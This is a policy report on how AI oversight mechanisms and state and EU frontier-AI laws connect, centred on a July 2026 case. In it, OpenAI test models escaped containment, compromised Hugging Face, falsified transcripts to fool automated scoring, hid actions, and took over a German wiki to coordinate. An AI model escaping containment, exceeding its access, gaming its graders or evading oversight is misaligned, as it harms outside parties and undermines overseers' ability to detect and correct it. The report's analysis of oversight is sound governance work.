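# Making AI audits, standards, incident reports and access arrangements work together, and the gaps left when they do not

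## The oversight mechanisms and what it means for them to work together

Standards bodies write technical requirements for companies that develop advanced AI models, auditors examine the companies' practices, state offices collect their reports of dangerous incidents, and the companies publish documents describing how they manage risk. Each of these is an oversight mechanism, an arrangement by which someone outside a development team learns about, checks or corrects what an AI developer does.

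Legislators, standards committees and the companies themselves set up these mechanisms separately. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites datasets of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and more than 200 US state and federal AI laws and regulations. It adds that no central body has the capacity or the authority to coordinate the field. An auditor may therefore find a weakness that never reaches the office collecting incident reports, and some risks may fall outside every rule.

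### Four laws that recur

Four laws, one European and three American, come up repeatedly in the oversight of the most capable models.

Faveri and colleagues describe the European Union's AI Act as a binding, risk-based system. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and adds separate requirements for general-purpose models, whose developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. It entered into force in August 2024. The requirements for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

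California's SB 53 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) requires developers of "frontier" models to publish safety documents, report serious incidents and leave employees free to raise concerns. Frontier models are very large general-purpose models, which the law identifies by the computing power used to train them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

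New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) places similar duties on frontier developers and has a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receive their filings. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern and adds a yearly independent audit, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

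### What each mechanism takes in, produces and hands on

A technical standard is a written specification that experts agree on in a standards body. A prominent example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, which Faveri and colleagues judge to be about as close to wide adoption as any AI standard could be this early. Committee members draw on technical knowledge and industry practice to write a list of requirements, which contains no facts about any particular company. Developers, assessors and lawmakers then use the list, and lawmakers sometimes give a standard legal force by citing it in a statute.

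Conformity assessment supplies those facts. An assessor compares technical documentation and test results with the requirements for a product or organisation, and issues a certificate or declaration that those requirements are met, which customers and market regulators can rely on. The European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write European standards to match the AI Act, and a system that meets those standards will be presumed to meet the Act's requirements too. Faveri and colleagues describe the Act as requiring third-party assessment of high-risk systems, though it lets providers assess many such systems themselves.

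An auditor examines the company as well as the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor works mostly from confidential material: model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. The auditor then writes a report. Under the Illinois law, according to Morrison Foerster, the developer keeps the full report, publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so officials initially see the same text as the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the unredacted report.

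Developers write their own safety frameworks, based on their own risk assessments and policy choices, and publish them on their websites. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, and how it protects unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters). A shorter transparency report accompanies each new model and, for large developers, summarises the risk assessments behind the release. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that departs from its framework, but the company sets the thresholds in it.

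Frameworks and audits are timed to a calendar or a product launch, whereas an incident report follows an event. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must notify California's Office of Emergency Services. The office's reporting form has fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can report through the same channel. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

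Whistleblower channels exist for problems that only staff can see, such as a published document they know is untrue. California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and share the disclosures each quarter with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. Employees outside these safety roles do not get these specific protections, but they keep their rights under California's general whistleblower statute.

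Much of the other checking depends on outside access. A developer might, for example, lend an unreleased model to an evaluation group so that the group can test its hacking ability. The testers use whatever access the developer grants, from ordinary queries to the model's internals, and produce test results. The contract usually determines who sees those results. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically grant non-public access through bespoke contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties but gives no third party a right of access. It also does not count lending a model for evaluation as deployment, so such an evaluation does not oblige the developer to publish a transparency report.

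### From requirement to correction

These mechanisms make more sense as a chain than as a list. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in 2024, presented transparency, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting as one package under the motto "trust but verify". As a chain, the package has five links, and the Illinois law will contain a version of each once its audits begin.

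| Link in the chain | Mechanisms that supply it | How it works under Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sets a requirement | Laws, standards, published frameworks | The developer writes a framework covering, among other things, the security of unreleased model weights |
| The developer produces evidence | Internal tests, transparency reports | The developer assesses its models and publishes summaries of the results |
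| Someone independent checks the evidence | Audits, conformity assessment, outside access | An auditor compares the company's practice with the law's framework requirements and notes material deviations |
| A finding reaches an authority | Audit reports, incident reports, whistleblower disclosures | The developer sends the redacted audit report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
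| Someone corrects the fault | Enforcement, changes by the developer, revised rules | The attorney general may seek a civil penalty if the developer has not followed its framework |

Incident reports and whistleblower disclosures can reach an authority without anyone having planned a check, so they are a valuable test of the requirements and audits earlier in the chain. If a company passes its audit and then reports a serious incident, either the auditor missed something or the requirement was wrong, and someone should find out which. Bommasani and colleagues make the related point that reports of harm can reveal where existing regulators have legal authority to act and where nobody does.

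The state laws use their firmest wording at the start of the chain. In California, developers "shall" publish and report, and the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review their reports. The office "may" then pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) likewise leaves sharing to the receiving office's discretion, though the office must at least consider sending reports to the attorney general. New York's attorney general now has a dedicated enforcement unit, announced on 17 November and described in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Such a unit can seek penalties for failing to publish, report, be truthful or follow a framework. SB 53 does not empower any office to order a company to repair a dangerous model, so in California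 repairs depend largely on the developer.

A body can also revise its requirements in light of what went wrong, and both states have provided for this. New York's office must include any recommended changes to the law in its annual report, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which developers and models the law covers.

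### Two meanings of interoperability

"Interoperability" began as an engineering term for the ability of digital systems to exchange data. Onikepe (2024), in *Interoperability in AI Governance*, describes how the term spread to AI governance and finds no agreement on what it means in that field. She asks whether it is processes, risk frameworks, data or regulations that are supposed to interoperate. *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024), a discussion paper from the multistakeholder Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, takes a broad view that includes how regulatory initiatives around the world could work together to be more effective.

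Faveri and colleagues distinguish technical from regulatory interoperability. They define technical interoperability as the "connection between more than one system, service, or platforms' infrastructures", which is meant to improve data management, productivity and user experience. They define regulatory interoperability as "the intentional overlap and consistency between rules", as when several countries write the same standard into their regulations. This is meant to ease international trade, lower the barriers for new companies and stop firms from seeking out the most lenient jurisdiction.

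For oversight mechanisms, technical interoperability means shared formats, identifiers and interfaces that let organisations exchange records and read them by machine. Illinois takes a small step towards this by requiring the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. Regulatory interoperability means enough consistency between rules that evidence produced under one can count under another. American states have gone further towards this second kind. California, New York and Illinois share the same core regulatory template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and Morrison Foerster advises developers preparing to comply with Illinois's law to begin with the documents they already wrote for the other two states.

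Oversight mechanisms work together when one can use what another produces, such as its definitions, evidence or findings, without starting again. In practice, people have two different goals in mind. One is consistency between jurisdictions, so that a developer can satisfy regulators in Brussels and Sacramento with much the same paperwork. The other is exchange between different kinds of mechanism, so that an incident report changes what the next auditor examines, or an audit finding leads a standards committee to revise a requirement.

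Most writing on AI interoperability concerns consistency. Faveri and colleagues illustrate it with the shipping container, whose standard dimensions let goods cross borders even though countries disagree about speed limits, drivers' hours and which side of the road to use. The example also shows the limits of consistency, because standard dimensions don't determine who inspects the contents, or whether the inspector's findings reach a customs officer with the power to hold the shipment. The main subject here is exchange between mechanisms, which concerns those inspections and what happens to the findings.

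Consistency can even reduce exchange. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then satisfies California law by doing so, even if the federal rule doesn't require any report to California. This spares the developer a duplicate filing, but the state office could stop receiving its incident reports. New York's law also lets developers follow a designated federal rule, but they must send New York's office a copy of each report when they file with the federal authorities, so the state still receives the information.

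### Coverage gaps and hand-off gaps

A coverage gap in AI oversight is a developer, model, stage of development or kind of harm that no mechanism reaches. A city would have a similar gap if nobody inspected food trucks because its restaurant inspection rules were written before the trucks became common.

A hand-off gap occurs when one mechanism produces a finding, but nobody able to act on it receives it or is required to act. For example, a restaurant inspector might smell gas and write it down. The inspection worked, but the kitchen may still explode because the form goes into a file at the hygiene department, which has no authority over gas pipes, and nobody calls the gas company.

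Coverage gaps and hand-off gaps need different remedies. Closing a coverage gap means widening a rule or creating a new mechanism. A hand-off gap calls for a recipient, a channel and a duty to respond, and more inspections would only add to the records that one body already holds. The state laws leave room for hand-off gaps between governments as well as within them. A single incident may have to be reported to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the Department of Financial Services in New York, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois, but neither California nor New York requires its office to alert the other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

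### Why complying with every rule does not show that the whole is covered

Even if a developer complies fully with all four laws, each finding of compliance shows only that it did what one rule required, and covers nothing outside that rule's scope. More findings help only if their scopes differ. The three state laws use closely similar definitions, which is convenient for developers, but a harm that California's definitions leave out is likely to be missing from New York's and Illinois's too.

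The state laws build their safety frameworks around catastrophic risk, which they define by mass casualties or very large property losses from a single incident. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover a wider range of risks, including what they call emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in many separate conversations could hurt a large number of people without any single incident meeting the laws' definition. If the developer left this problem out of its framework, an Illinois auditor could still correctly report that the developer had complied with the law's framework requirements.

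Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a partial unit of analysis as enough to judge the whole. Their example is evaluating one component in isolation. A model may pass its tests even though the company has weak security or makes poor decisions, and a model that the company never releases can still cause harm. The same error is possible with documents. An auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it, so an audit from March and an incident report from July may both be accurate but describe different systems. Someone who treats them as evidence about the same system will draw the wrong conclusion.

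Compliance with individual rules still matters, because the mechanisms cannot work together if one is missing. Other laws may also apply where AI-specific laws leave a gap. Faveri and colleagues note that American authorities also rely on consumer protection, anti-discrimination and product liability law, and a lawsuit over self-harm might succeed where a frontier safety law provides no remedy. Determining whether the developer's practices are covered therefore requires asking, for each harm, which mechanism would detect it, who would receive the finding, and what the recipient would then have to do.

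## One incident followed through the rules: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their closed test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not instructed them to do this. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by late August, was also involved. State officials, the European Commission and outside researchers responded, so there is an unusually full record of what existing oversight produces after a serious failure and who receives it.

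### From the first alert to the published reports

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

- 27 June: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
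- 5 July: After a second alert, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
- 11 to 13 July: The models compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.
- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.
- 19 July: OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems.
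- 20 July: OpenAI concluded that its models were probably responsible, told Hugging Face and began containment.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its role publicly.
- 29 July: Hugging Face published a technical account. On the same day OpenAI agreed the terms of an outside investigation with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems.
- 31 July: European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI had briefed them, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.
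- 5 August: OpenAI staff described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference.
- 24 August: Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to OpenAI. Fifteen state attorneys general had written to the company earlier in the month, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).
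- 9 September: Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state considered the event to be below SB 53's reporting threshold.
- 14 October: Euronews, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.
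- 24 November: Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, noted that the Commission had asked both companies for further information.

OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. A reporting duty that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have started only then.

An internal team had already noticed models gaining forbidden internet access in May, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. After the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of what responders had found. This was a hand-off gap inside a single company, because the finding did not lead the people with authority to keep the tests on hold. OpenAI did tell the supplier of the affected software about a vulnerability on 6 July, the day after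 it found the compromise. Notifying suppliers is a long-established practice in software security, so staff knew whom to tell.

### California's reporting duty

The breach led to no mandatory incident report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) anticipated this in July. Three of the law's four incident categories require kinds of actual harm that did not occur. The other requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought deception could be argued, but that the catastrophic risk would be hard to establish because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

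The New York and Illinois laws could not fill the gap because they were not yet in force, and they use essentially the same definition anyway. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met that definition.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote, outsiders could not tell whether the models had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that some had. The models had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts (records of a model's actions and reasoning) that METR evaluated, though every case it saw was small in scale. They were mainly trying to fool the test's automated scoring system, so lawyers could still disagree about whether they had deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. A state office needs facts like these to judge whether an incident is reportable, but it is supposed to get them from incident reports. Arnold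 and Llerena would instead base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks.

A wider duty that covered near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, might also have applied before the breach, because the alert of 27 June concerned one. New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The same deadline for near misses would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the models compromised Hugging Face. California's usual 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. Preventing the breach would also have required OpenAI's staff to recognise the alert as a near miss, when in fact they let the test continue, and an official to read the report and respond within days.

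OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, sooner after discovering the breach than either deadline would have required. Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws require only a date and a brief summary, and OpenAI's later disclosures went well beyond that. Arnold and Llerena had also listed questions that the first announcements left open, including how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI's August report answered both, although Forlini notes that it omitted the specific instructions researchers gave the models. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and no California office had to review it, whereas one would have had to review a mandatory report.

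According to Pho, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, attributes the outcome to Governor Newsom's decision to sign that bill after vetoing Wiener's broader one, SB 1047.

### The attorneys general

The letter from the 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to release more details about the incident. Alabama's Steve Marshall went further and issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. Alabama has none of the three state frontier laws, so Marshall must have relied on other authority. Attorneys general can therefore use general investigative powers to look into an incident that a specialised AI law does not cover.

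Subpoenas are a less dependable source of information than a reporting duty, because an attorney general must first learn of the event and then decide to pursue it. In this case, the public disclosures in July came before the subpoena. The response to a subpoena also goes to the official who issued it, and neither California's Office of Emergency Services nor the EU's AI Office has any obvious right to a copy. OpenAI published its technical report two days after the subpoena, but the subpoena is unlikely to have been the reason, since OpenAI had been working on the investigation since July.

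### An investigation on agreed terms

The most detailed outside evidence came from an investigation that no law required. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was contracting with METR, spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR sets out the terms of the investigation in its report.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

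- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
- What instructions did the models receive?
- What were the key actions, and in what order?
- How did the models reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
- Did separate copies of the models collaborate?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

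OpenAI asked for the last of these. The rest closely resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post. In that post, METR also suggested examining whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left out these three questions. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

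OpenAI set the investigation's scope as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They could not query the research model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not collect data directly from OpenAI's systems, but they could request more, and OpenAI supplied additional datasets several times. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that the models had exchanged, and they had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers.

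The agreement allowed METR to describe the broad scope and terms of the work, and allowed OpenAI to redact any other non-public information from the published report. For example, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

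METR acknowledges other weaknesses. There was too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. METR took no payment, but estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It also says that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings, describes OpenAI as very forthcoming, and considers the exercise an excellent precedent.

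Some critics objected online that OpenAI had imposed extremely restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted editorial independence for investigators and access comparable to that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. They suggested that legislation should require both after severe incidents if companies do not offer them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the investigation as the only external one of the breach and cite its restrictions as evidence that how much authority an auditor should have remains unresolved.

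METR's account already contains most of what its critics object to, so there is little disagreement about the facts. The dispute is over whether work done on these terms should be called independent. The investigators reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI controlled what they investigated, the period they covered, the data they received and part of the published text. Their findings about what the models did between 7 and 13 July rest on a large body of evidence and deserve considerable weight. The findings don't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or that its repairs will work, because the investigators agreed not to examine either.

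OpenAI and five other companies later signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. No comparable outside inquiry has covered the topics that METR's agreement excluded.

### Whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office

OpenAI also notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It had briefed the Commission by 31 July, eleven days after it linked the breach to its own models.

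Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says that the AI Office judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. The office included Anthropic because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. According to Uuk, in late November, four months after the breach, the Commission was still asking how many incidents had occurred, as well as where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

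Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the breach. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Centre for European Policy, August 2026), Küsters argues that it probably did not. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. He reads the incident-reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) as applying to providers of models already on the market. The breach came from an internal test, and the main model was unreleased. Küsters concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the breach to the AI Office, and he considers this gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

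Bastians and Herbosch (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026) argue the opposite, that this breach was reportable, but warn that similar incidents in future may not be. Andrš (*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026) likewise argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases publicly. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that providers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

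The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a limit that may be decisive. MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this limit applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. One could argue that OpenAI never intended a real-world test, or that the test became one as soon as the models reached Hugging Face. In addition, an argument based on the research model's unreleased status does not automatically extend to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to sell or already selling. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the Act was designed as product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market.

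Even if the duty applies to models in testing, the breach may not have been serious enough to trigger it. Fischer and Presta point out that it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches.

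The same uncertainty arose in May, when OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal report. It adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

So far the AI Office has been able to pursue the Hugging Face breach although these questions remain unsettled. A clear duty to report would still help, because a company that reports voluntarily has more freedom over what to include, and the office found the voluntary documents inadequate. Since August the office has also been able to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but Soares found that experts disagree about how this works for a model that was never on that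 market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers are sufficient and that the office mainly lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

### The German wiki

A second episode became public in September 2026. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over an inactive German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts over two months and used the site to communicate with each other. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning that the models had behaved in ways nobody intended. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports, citing Reuters, that the company's leadership had known for weeks before speaking publicly.

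OpenAI later filed an incident report with the European Commission. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing but would not give its date, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. TNW observes that such an incident has no obvious reporting deadline, because the Code of Practice sets deadlines for cybersecurity breaches and serious harm.

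In neither case did an oversight body detect the problem first. Hugging Face announced its own breach, and outside researchers uncovered the wiki. The wiki had no security team to notice the activity, which may help explain why it remained hidden from the public for so much longer. A legal duty on developers to report incidents would not fully solve this, because it depends on the developer noticing the incident and recognising that it matters.

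Prompt discovery also does not guarantee that the right person hears about an incident. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox.

### What each mechanism produced

The table covers the Hugging Face breach alone.

| Mechanism | Was it triggered? | What it produced | Who could act on it |
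|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting under California's SB 53 | No. State officials placed the event below the threshold | No mandatory report | The Office of Emergency Services would have had to review a report |
| Incident reporting in New York and Illinois, and Illinois's annual audits | No. The laws were not yet in force | Nothing | Nobody under these laws |
| Serious-incident duty under the EU AI Act | Disputed, though OpenAI notified the AI Office | A briefing by 31 July and documents that the office found insufficient | The AI Office |
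| AI Office requests for information | Yes | Formal questions to OpenAI, with further questions in November | The AI Office, though experts dispute how far its powers reach unreleased models |
| State attorneys general | Yes, by their own decision | A letter from 15 attorneys general and a subpoena from Alabama | The attorneys general. Only the subpoena legally required an answer |
| METR and Redwood Research investigation | Yes, by agreement with OpenAI | A private report to OpenAI and a redacted public report on seven questions | OpenAI. Regulators could read the public version but had no duty to respond |
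| OpenAI's technical report | Voluntary | A dated account, earlier warning signs and a plan of repairs | OpenAI, which set its own remedies |

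## Setting the definitions and thresholds that decide what is covered

Every legal duty on an AI developer applies only under certain conditions, such as when the developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, earns more than a set revenue, releases the model, or discovers a certain kind of harm. Often several conditions must be met at once, and many coverage gaps arise because a case meets some but not others. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, California's law applied to OpenAI as a company, but the event did not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident.

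### The triggers in the four laws

Both the EU and the three American states rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safeguards, once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

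| Trigger | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations, for the systemic-risk duties | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue | None | Above $500 million in the previous calendar year, for the fuller duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| Market release | Brings in the provider's duties, though lawyers dispute whether some begin earlier | Requires a transparency report | Same as California | Same as California |
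| Internal use | No separate trigger | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Same as New York |
| Harm that makes an incident reportable | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition as California | Same definition as California |

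The revenue test separates large frontier developers, which must publish a safety framework, from smaller ones. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. However, the civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that concealed an incident would break the law without facing those penalties.

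Legislators chose the revenue test mainly to protect small companies. An earlier version of SB 53 set the figure at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original bill had no revenue test and applied to models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The state later adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

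The state laws still differ in scope and timing. The New York State Senate limited the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempted academic research at the state's accredited universities. Illinois requires neither safety frameworks nor audits until January 2028.

The EU and Colorado have also based coverage on what an AI system is used for. The EU's high-risk categories include recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and the safety of critical infrastructure. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, covered systems that make or substantially influence "consequential decisions" about people in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Both definitions would cover a recruitment tool, but only the EU's would cover a safety component in a power grid. Colorado's legislature has since amended the act, so anyone checking compliance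 will need the current text.

### A leading model below the state threshold

The tenfold difference in compute thresholds matters in practice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification on Twitter, this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. The state laws also count that later training, so the figure can fairly be compared with their threshold.

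Suppose, for illustration, that one of these models took 6 × 10²⁵ operations in its initial training and 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning. The total, 8 × 10²⁵, is eight times the EU threshold but only 80% of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The model would face the EU's systemic-risk duties but would not count as a frontier model in those three states, however capable it was.

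Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as it had trained at least one larger model, and Kaplan's word "most" implies that it has. Its revenue is also far above $500 million. The table separates what the laws would require for the smaller model from what they would still require of the company.

| Duty | For the model at 8 × 10²⁵ operations | For a company that has also trained a model above 10²⁶ |
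|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk duties | Apply, unless the company rebuts the presumption | Apply to the larger model as well |
| State safety framework | Need not cover this model | Must cover the larger model |
| State transparency report | Not required | Required when the company releases the larger model |
| State summaries of internal-use risk | Not required | Required for the larger model |
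| State critical safety incident report | Voluntary | Mandatory if the incident concerns the larger model |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Need not examine this model | Examines compliance for the larger model |
| Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois | This model does not trigger one | Required if the company develops, deploys or operates the larger model in the state |
| California whistleblower protections | Apply | Apply |

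The whistleblower protections still apply because California's legislature put them in a separate chapter with its own definitions. That chapter refers to "foundation models", meaning broadly trained general-purpose models of any size. A safety employee at Anthropic could therefore report, with legal protection, a catastrophic danger from the smaller model to the attorney general, even though Anthropic would have no duty under SB 53 to report an incident involving that model. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

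Anthropic could close part of this gap voluntarily by writing its safety framework to cover all its models. SB 53 penalises a large developer that departs from its own framework, so an attorney general could then argue that the company must follow the framework for its smaller models too.

A company whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ operations would not be a frontier developer, even if its models were among the best in the world. None of the state duties in the table would apply to it, and its employees would not have the special whistleblower protections. California's legislature foresaw that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might eventually pose catastrophic risks, and it stated that further legislation might then be necessary. But it used compute to identify the frontier, and Kaplan's disclosure shows that some leading models fall below that threshold.

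Small differences in wording also affect which companies the laws cover. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" or has started to train a frontier model, so a company probably remains covered after it moves to more efficient methods. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* instead refers to a person who "trains" one. A company that once trained a large model but now trains only smaller ones could argue that the Illinois definition no longer applies to it.

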